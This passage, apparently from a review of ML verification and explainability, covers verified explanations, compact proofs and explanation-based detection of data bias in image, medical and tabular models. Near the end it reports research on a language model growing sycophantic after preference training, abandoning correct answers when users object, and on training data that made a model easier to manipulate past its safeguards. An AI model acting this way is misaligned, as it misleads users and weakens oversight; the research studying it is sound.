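The organisers set these problems, but the tools did not necessarily solve them. The largest network had only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Each concerned a particular property, so even solving all 18 would not establish that the classifier is right about photographs in general.

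A verifier is also a program that can contain mistakes. The competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, so the network in the car might behave differently near a decision boundary from the mathematical function in the proof. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 so that a tool can no longer overturn another's proof with a counterexample that works only because of a numerical tolerance.

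In the same year, the competition introduced a richer language for stating properties, including properties that relate several networks or several runs of the same network. This could be as useful as faster tools, because many properties engineers care about are hard to express as local robustness.

### Verified explanations

Local robustness lets every feature change. If an engineer instead holds some features fixed and proves that changes to the rest cannot alter the decision, the fixed features form an explanation with a guarantee. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it formally. Divide the features of an input x into a set A and the remainder B. Then A is a verified explanation if

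for every x′ that matches x on A, ‖x_B − x′_B‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here f is the model, ‖x_B − x′_B‖ measures the change to the features in B, and δ is the largest change in the output that the engineer will tolerate. For a classifier, the condition is that the class stays the same. The explanation is optimal if letting any one feature in A vary along with B would break the guarantee.

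A verified explanation specifies exactly which changes are harmless, whereas attribution scores may reveal nothing about how a model responds to changes. The size of a verified explanation is hard to interpret without knowing ε. If ε is 0, nothing can change and the explanation is empty. As ε grows, the explanation generally has to include more pixels.

Wu and colleagues compute these explanations with an algorithm called VeriX+:

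1. **Rank the pixels.** Let one pixel at a time vary by up to ε, and calculate a lower limit on the output for the predicted class. Put the pixels that can lower it least at the front of the queue.
2. **Check a batch.** Take the first half of the queue and ask a verifier whether those pixels can all vary together without changing the class. If so, move them to B.
3. **Check the rest.** Ask the same question about the second half, with everything already in B also free to vary.
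4. **Split the batches that fail.** Divide each of them in half and repeat. A single pixel that fails goes into A.

Each check compares the predicted class with the alternatives, starting with the most likely alternative. If the predicted class can change, the first comparison will usually show this, and the verifier can skip the rest.

The order of the queue affects the result. Suppose an image has four pixels and the class "pedestrian" leads by 2.2. Varying the pixels can reduce this lead by up to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively, and the reductions add up. VeriX+ starts with the two weakest pixels, which together reduce the lead by at most 1, and moves them to B. Adding the next weakest brings the total to 2, which is still below 2.2. Adding the strongest would bring it to 4, so the explanation is that one pixel.

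An algorithm that started with the strongest pixel would move it to B at a cost of 2. It could then move no others, so the explanation would contain three pixels. Both explanations are optimal by the definition, because neither contains an unnecessary pixel. Finding the smallest explanation would usually take far too long.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX+ with their earlier version, VeriX, on the first 100 test images from each of three collections, leaving out images for which no explanation was necessary because every pixel could vary. These are the averages for their convolutional networks, a type designed for images:

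| Images | Pixels per image | Explanation, VeriX | Explanation, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 106 | 101 | 439 s | 42 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 569 | 356 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 665 | 554 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

The saving in time is large, but a person learns little from an explanation that consists of more than half the pixels in a photograph. The guarantees also cover only small changes, of 5% for digits and 1% for the other collections.

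### Explanation size as a warning sign

Wu and colleagues also asked whether the size of an explanation could indicate a wrong answer. For one digit classifier, the average explanation had 177 pixels when the answer was right and 399 when it was wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to predict mistakes from explanation size and the model's confidence. It was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

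A second test measured how well explanation size separated digits from unrelated images. The team gave a digit classifier 300 digits, 300 photographs of animals and vehicles, and 300 traffic signs, after converting the colour images to grey and cropping them to size. They measured the separation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unrelated image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect separation.

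The AUROC was 93% for the animals and vehicles and 98% for the traffic signs. In both comparisons, explanation size had a higher AUROC than the baseline, a standard method that treats an input as suspicious if the model gives its top class a low probability.

These are good results on an easy problem. The digit classifier had two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by a layer of 20 units, so it was tiny even by the standards of the verification competition. Traffic signs also look very different from the handwritten digits, which are pale strokes on a black background, so a program that only measured average brightness might separate many of the images too. The experiments did not include a shift as subtle as the one between pedestrians on lit and unlit roads.

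Explanation size also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained a second digit classifier partly on images altered to cause mistakes. Its explanations for correctly classified digits averaged 128 pixels, compared with 177 for the first classifier, so an unusually large explanation is not by itself a sign of biased data.

### Larger networks and realistic inputs

Verifiers often run out of time on larger networks. When this happens, VeriX+ has to keep the pixel being checked in the explanation, even though that pixel may be irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues found that such an explanation covered a large part of the image for a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units.

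The solution is to report features in three groups. The algorithm calls a feature invariant if the verifier proves that it can safely vary, counterfactual if the verifier finds a change that alters the decision, and unknown if the verifier runs out of time. In a small example with nine features from breast cancer data, the older definition gave an explanation of three features, two of which were included only because of timeouts. The new definition identified three counterfactual features and one unknown.

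FaVeX also saves time by switching between batches and single features, reusing work from earlier checks, and searching more efficiently for changes that alter the decision. It can find counterfactual features in networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units. The guarantee in such an explanation holds only if both the counterfactual and the unknown features stay fixed.

Many of the changes a verifier checks would never occur. Pixels can vary independently, so the region around a photograph consists mostly of images with faint, random speckles. A model's response to one of these images can force the explanation to include a pixel that makes no difference in any real photograph. Hooker and Mentch found a related weakness in methods that shuffle features.

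One remedy is to add a second model that recognises realistic inputs, and to require the guarantee only for those. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that this can make explanations much harder to compute. For a decision tree alone, a program can find, in polynomial time, an explanation from which no feature can be removed. When a neural network decides which inputs are realistic, the problem becomes NP-hard, because the program has to reason about the network as well as the tree. Explaining the two models together is at least as hard as explaining the harder of the two alone.

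This result concerns the worst case, so particular explanations may still be easy to find. But the remedy also assumes that the second model correctly judges which images are realistic. If engineers train that model on the manufacturer's images, it may classify unlit roads as unrealistic, and the guarantee would then exclude the scenes the detector handles worst.

### Compact proofs

Verified explanations use proof to explain a decision. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the reverse in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof. The explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to work out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned.

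The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, from different random seeds. Each one read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The trained models all worked in much the same way. A transformer uses attention to weight the parts of its input. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copied the number that received the most.

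There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. The team used its understanding of the mechanism to write proofs that needed far less computation:

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | at least 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's parts separately and check only simplified inputs | 34 million | at least 95.3% |
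| Use more of the description of the mechanism | 2 million | at least 70.2% |

The models were equally accurate in every row. The proved figure falls because the description of the mechanism is not quite complete. The parameters also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof that leaves out their details has to allow for their most harmful combination. Without one of the team's techniques for limiting this effect, the last figure drops from 70.2% to 34.9%. In a network with many layers, the worst-case errors can build up until the proof guarantees nothing.

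A compact proof therefore also tests an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof. This is a stricter standard than the average fidelity of a surrogate model, because a proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out.

Unlike proofs of local robustness, these proofs concern accuracy over a whole population of inputs. Someone must still specify that population and the right answers. Gross and colleagues gave every sequence of four numbers the same probability, and the right answer, the largest number, is easy to define. It is not possible to specify either the population or the right answers for images of pedestrians.

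Writing such proofs by hand for each model would be impractical. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct them from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe another network's activity in several layers with a single set of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the bounds are informative within some layers but not for the model as a whole. Much of the error comes from interactions between features. When the researchers retrained the crosscoder with a penalty on these interactions, keeping only one feature per neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% before.

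A more modest aim is to prove that an explanation matches one part of a model near a given input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model because the substitutes have features that are easier to label. It uses a verifier to put an upper bound on the difference between the original part and its substitute when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about a transformer's attention from a single input to a neighbourhood around it.

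Ladner and Althoff found that the explanations were fragile. In GPT-2, an early language model, replacing one word with a synonym could leave little overlap between the 20 most active features before and after (0.27 in the worst layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). By including the verifier's limits in training, they reduced the proved difference between one layer and its substitute by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 features after the changes. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases after a single synonym replacement. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model.

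## Finding data bias with explanations that work

An accurate explanation can show that a model relies on something irrelevant to its task, and engineers can then look for the cause in the training data. Suppose that explanations of the invented pedestrian detector highlight zebra crossings as well as people. The engineers could trace this to the data in four steps:

1. **Check the explanation.** They paint the crossing out of some images and see whether the detector's score falls.
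2. **Judge the feature.** They decide whether the detector should depend on it. A detector that needs a crossing will miss people who cross elsewhere.
3. **Count it in the data.** They find crossings in 90% of the training images with a pedestrian and 10% of those without.
4. **Compare the count with the conditions of use.** If the figures on the road are 12% and 10%, the pattern barely holds there, and the correlation is spurious.

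The first two steps reveal a fault in the model, and the last two trace it to the data. This approach suits spurious correlations because the misleading feature is in the image, where a heat map can highlight it. It is less suited to the manufacturer's shortage of night scenes, because nothing in a daytime image can be highlighted to show that night scenes are missing.

### Wolves, horses and chest X-rays

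In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately biased a classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME explanations for the same images.

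| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but snow is an easy bias to spot, and 12 students had thought of it without any explanation. The study also had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their minds simply because they looked at the images twice.

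A second experiment by the same team used a fault that nobody had planted. In the messages about atheism and Christianity, words such as "Posting" predicted the label. The original classifier scored 94.0% on held-out messages, and a version trained without many of these words scored 88.6%. On new web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at picking the cleaned version, whereas an engineer who relied on the held-out score would have picked the original.

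Photographers' tags on horse pictures are another case of unplanned bias. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well on the test set. The researchers explained the models' decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

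The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and neither they nor the benchmark's users noticed the tags for many years.

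Both models trained on the tagged pictures, but only the Fisher vector model learned to rely on the tags. The neural network had already trained on other data. An engineer who looked only at explanations of the neural network would have seen sensible heat maps and missed the fault in the dataset, so sensible explanations are weak evidence that the data are sound.

Inspecting heat maps one by one is also slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method that groups similar ones automatically. For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders, tags on portrait pictures, tags on landscape pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square, which manual inspection of heat maps for all 20 classes had missed. The padding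 was not in the original photographs, so a search for data bias has to cover how engineers prepare the data as well as how they collect them.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models from similar data. Their 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital, while their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, so a model could use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis.

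The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. To check other possible causes, the researchers tried simpler models, which did no better. They also counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, but the drop remained, so a different definition of the disease did not explain it.

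Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. These markers differed in style between the sources. When the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The swaps are much better evidence than the maps alone because they test the models' behaviour directly.

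The study also shows why testing at another hospital may not be enough. In both the training data and the Spanish data, patients' positions differed between positive and negative images, so a model that relied on position could have kept some of its accuracy in Spain. An explanation can reveal such a shortcut even when the external test has the same bias.

### When users do not know what to look for

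These successes depended on someone recognising that a highlighted feature was suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who do not know what the suspicious feature is. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they linked one class to a planted signal: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

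To confirm that a model relied on its signal, they added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the linked class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals. They then examined three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples.

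For feature attribution, they compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the averages for images that contained the tag:

| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
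| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. For the dogs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in the normal model than in the spurious one. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model was normal or spurious. The methods struggled to find the blurred background even in spurious models, with similarities of only 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays.

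An engineer who does not know about a spurious signal may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the heat maps of spurious and normal models on ordinary images, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the tag or the stripes. But for the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. Two normal models might differ as much, though, and without that comparison the figures are hard to interpret.

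Concept-based explanations revealed the tag and the stripes if the tester included them among the concepts, and they raised fewer false alarms. They were poor at revealing the blur even when the tester included it. When the tester tried only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, the explanations did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. Rankings of training examples had a similar limitation. For a spurious model, more of the top-ranked examples contained the signal, but only if the tester started from an image that contained it too.

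Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
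|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told about the signals, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. The difference was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people had become unsure of the model rather than rejecting it. Training examples lowered the rating of the normal model just as much. Only people who knew about the signals and saw concept-based explanations leaned towards rejection. The explanations were therefore of some use to uninformed users, but a manufacturer could not rely on them to stop a faulty model.

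### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than these tests suggest. They first criticised the measure that compares heat maps on ordinary images. In a simulation, it hardly distinguished an ideal explanation method, which had a similarity of 0.991, from one that produced pure noise, which had 0.996.

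They proposed training a classifier to judge, from an explanation alone, whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new models, where guessing would get 50%. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

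On one of the two image collections, the classifier was right for 99% to 100% of heat maps. It was almost as accurate on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the linked class, where people could see nothing wrong. On the other collection, its accuracy with heat maps was 72% to 83%. Across both collections, its accuracy was 68% to 89% with rankings of training examples and 57% to 74% with concepts.

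This answers the claim that the explanations contain no trace of an unknown signal, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The classifier had been trained on 140 models labelled as spurious or normal, and the test models contained the same type of signal. It had therefore been trained to detect a signal that was unknown only to a person looking at the images. A manufacturer with one detector and an undiscovered bias has no such labelled models, and would need unbiased data to train the normal ones. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on some types of signal and try it on another.

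Engineers can test a dataset for suspected biases without examining the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut in X-rays, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains the shortcut it detects. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts that nobody had built a detector for.

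### Clinicians and biased predictions

People who use a model at work have less time to look for faults than its developers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

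The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some blatant biases. One model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
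| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little or not at all, but even the top of that range is well below the 11.3 points lost. The clinicians were trying to diagnose patients rather than audit a model, so this is evidence against explanations as a safeguard during diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about whether explanations help developers who can study hundreds of heat maps and then check the training data.

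Even with an ordinary model, adding explanations to predictions may do little to improve people's accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

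### From outputs to training examples

Heat maps leave engineers to work out which training examples taught the model its habit. Influence functions estimate this from gradients. The usual formula for the influence of a training example z on the loss for a case z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Roughly, the score is high when training on z changes the parameters in a way that also lowers the loss on z′. H is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

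A bias often comes from a group of examples. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, describe Gopher, a system that searches for groups responsible for unfair outcomes. It measures the responsibility of a group S as

R(S) = (F − F₋ₛ) / F

where F is the model's unfairness and F₋ₛ is its unfairness after retraining without S. Suppose a model approves 70% of older loan applicants and 50% of younger ones, so F is 0.20. If removing S reduces the gap to 0.09, the responsibility of S is 0.55. Gopher estimates the effect of removal to avoid retraining the model for every group, and reports groups that a short rule can describe.

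In a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, and removing their records reduced the gap between age groups by 55%. Older customers may really have repaid more reliably, and removing accurate records can also narrow a gap, so this result does not prove that the records were wrong. "Bias" here means a difference in outcomes, so engineers need outside evidence to decide whether the data misrepresent anyone.

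A US income dataset is known to exaggerate the link between being male and having a high income, because it records household income for married people and includes more married men than married women. For a neural network trained on these data, Gopher's top three groups each reduced unfairness by 6% to 12%. Pradhan and colleagues found that their estimates were much less accurate for neural networks than for simpler models.

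In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training text responsible for what a language model learned. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the property, the removed sentences were probably responsible. The researchers then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set.

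For the largest grammar model, the best methods scored up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35%. Of the sentences that one method ranked as most influential for a fact, only 19% mentioned both things the fact connected, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris but not France. Some of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, so the rankings are useful leads, but they are not reliable enough for deciding which data to delete.

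*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. A manufacturer could guard against this by naming its method before running it.

Newer methods trace behaviour through a model's internal activity. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients of that activity because language models have too many parameters for older methods to handle easily. *Concept Influence* (2026) attributes a behaviour to training data through concepts people can interpret. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) models a behaviour as a weighted sum of interpretable features and estimates how each training example shifts it. This analysis exposed religious stereotyping in a model's safety behaviour before fine-tuning and identified training examples that mainly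 affected features nobody meant to change.

### Biases that no single example contains

All of these methods assume that some examples are more responsible than others. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where this hardly holds. They studied how often a language model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the chosen response in each pair over the rejected one.

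The roughly 260,000 pairs contained no obvious cause. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and a search found only 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact. None of these showed a model giving up a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 examples with a method that works for other behaviours had little effect.

The cause was which models wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a small one the rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised the trained model's rate to 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

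The COVID-19 data had a similar flaw, since in both datasets the source of an example predicted its label. Records of where each example came from would have revealed this more easily than inspecting individual examples.

Engineers can also compare all the chosen responses with all the rejected ones before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often label. They test which features differ significantly between the two sets, and an engineer decides which of those features the model should not learn. The method suggested that training on Dolci, the collection that supplied OLMo's pairs, could weaken a model's safeguards. A model trained on Dolci was indeed easier to manipulate into breaking its rules than before preference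 training.

The team also planted five traits, including overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness, by altering 5% of the training data. They tried four ways to stop a model from learning these traits. Adding a prompt that accounted for the trait, adjusting the model's internal activity during training, and correcting the reward all worked fairly consistently. Deleting the affected words was less reliable for traits spread thinly through the text. Because the researchers already knew which traits to look for, this experiment shows that engineers can suppress a known bias. The weakened safeguards in Dolci, which nobody had planted, are better evidence that engineers can discover an unknown one.

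## Whether a failed explanation is evidence of data bias

Engineers can search the training data for the feature that a successful explanation highlights, but a failed explanation gives them no feature to look for. In discussing how to monitor a system in service, Delseny and colleagues suggest that one could treat a decision as suspect if nobody can explain it. They add that this "seems hard to apply" in practice, without saying why. One likely reason is false alarms, because explanations also fail for reasons unrelated to the data.

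Their suggestion concerns a single decision. It takes a longer argument to get from a failed explanation to a fault in the training data:

1. Data bias changes the model's behaviour in the affected region, such as night scenes.
2. Explanations of the model are measurably worse in that region.
3. Engineers can exclude the other causes of worse explanations.
4. The failure therefore indicates data bias.

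According to the first two claims, bias leads to failure, but reaching the conclusion requires inferring bias from failure. A flat battery stops a car from starting, but a car that won't start may be out of fuel instead. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether engineers can exclude other causes.

### The fidelity gap

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure how much worse explanations are for some groups than for others. They compute fidelity, here the share of cases where the surrogate agrees with the model, both over all cases (F) and for each group j (Fⱼ). They then derive two fidelity gaps. The maximum gap from average is F − Fⱼ for the group with the lowest fidelity. The mean gap is the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups.

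Suppose the invented manufacturer uses LIME to explain 900 day images and 100 night images. The surrogates match the detector's output on 95% of the day images and 80% of the night images. Overall fidelity is 93.5%, the maximum gap from average is 13.5 percentage points, and the mean gap is 15 points. An engineer who saw only the overall figure would not suspect a problem at night.

Measuring fidelity requires no labels, so the manufacturer could use raw footage from test drives. A fidelity gap would therefore be a convenient warning sign, provided it is evidence of data bias.

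Balagopalan and colleagues looked for gaps in four datasets about people. They trained a logistic regression (a linear model) and a neural network on each, then explained the predictions. These are the gaps for LIME, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Groups | Linear: maximum from average | Linear: mean | Neural: maximum from average | Neural: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two, by sex | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
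| Passing the bar exam | Five, by race | 2.0 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Two, by sex | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two, by race | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Explanations can be much worse for one group than another, but it is less clear that the training data are to blame. Gaps remained after the team trained models on equal numbers of cases from each group, and the worst-explained group was not always a minority.

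With two groups, the maximum gap from average equals the mean gap multiplied by the better-explained group's share of the cases. For the neural network on the income data, the maximum gap from average (6.9) is about a third of the mean gap (20.6), so the worse-explained group made up about two-thirds of the people. An engineer who blamed the poor explanations on a shortage of examples would have collected more data about the group that was already larger.

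Part of the gap also came from the explanation method. SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because its scores add up to the model's output by design, but gaps appeared when the team limited it to fewer features. The team then refitted LIME's surrogates, giving extra weight to the cases the surrogates had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, although the team reports a significant improvement only for the income data, at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The models and their training data had not changed, so any improvement must have come from the method.

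### Simulated faults in the data

Researchers can separate these causes if they create the data themselves. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 cases. Each case belonged to one of two groups and had two features, C and L, which set the chance of a "yes" outcome at either 10% or 90%. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on 70% of the cases, then used LIME to explain the models' predictions for the rest, with 1,000 altered copies of each case. They trained every model with and without the group as an input, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

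They then varied one condition at a time:

- **Under-sampling:** they cut one group's share of the training data from 50% to 5%.
- **Covariate shift:** they removed one group's training cases with low values of L, until the training data covered only 20% of the range in the test data.
- **Concept shift:** they made L affect the outcome differently in the two groups.
- **Omitted variable:** they withheld C from the model.

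The table shows the mean fidelity gap, in percentage points, at the most extreme setting of the first three conditions.

| Condition | Linear, without group | Linear, with group | Neural, without group | Neural, with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-sampling | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Covariate shift | 0.05 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 4.46 |
| Concept shift | 0.04 | 0.55 | 27.63 | 5.92 |

The figures 1.60 and 0.52 may be swapped, because another passage of the paper gives 1.6 for the neural network. Withholding C raised the neural network's gap from 0.09 to 1.55 points when C strongly affected the outcome, but hardly changed the linear model's gap.

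Under-sampling had almost no effect on models that did not receive the group as an input. The neural network's gap was 0.19 points whether the smaller group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Both groups followed the same rule, so a model could learn it from the larger group and apply it to the smaller one. Data bias therefore does not always change the model, contrary to the argument's first claim. For the invented detector, however, day images are a poor substitute for night ones, because a person under a street lamp looks different from a person in daylight.

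Covariate shift supports the argument better. The neural network's gap was 0.18 points with full coverage. With 20% coverage, it rose to 0.84 points when the group was not an input and 4.46 points when it was. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that the model generalises poorly to the part of the range missing from its training data. But these effects are small for such a severe fault. If fidelity is around 95%, a gap of 4.46 points needs about 180 cases in each group to reach statistical significance, and a gap of 0.84 points needs more than 5,000.

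### The largest gap came from a real difference

The gap of 27.63 points did not come from a fault in the data. In the concept-shift experiment, the chance of a "yes" was 90% if i was at least 0 and 10% otherwise, where

i = 0.5C + bL − 0.2

In one group, b was always 0.5. In the other, it was 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, settings that Mhasawade and colleagues call low, moderate and high concept shift. At the low setting, the two groups therefore do not differ. At the high setting, a larger L makes "yes" more likely in one group and less likely in the other.

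This difference was part of the simulated population, and the sample reproduced it accurately, so an engineer who took the gap as a sign of data bias would have been wrong. The neural network was missing an input, and adding the group reduced the gap from 27.63 to 5.92 points.

Much of the gap probably arises because the network compensates for not having that input. L tends to be 0.7 higher in one group than in the other, so a flexible model can partly infer the group from L. It can then learn a curve that changes direction between the groups, which LIME's straight-line surrogate cannot fit.

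### Mixed results on census data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on the census income data for 48,842 people that Balagopalan and colleagues had used. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately. To create a covariate shift, they removed men who worked long hours from the training data.

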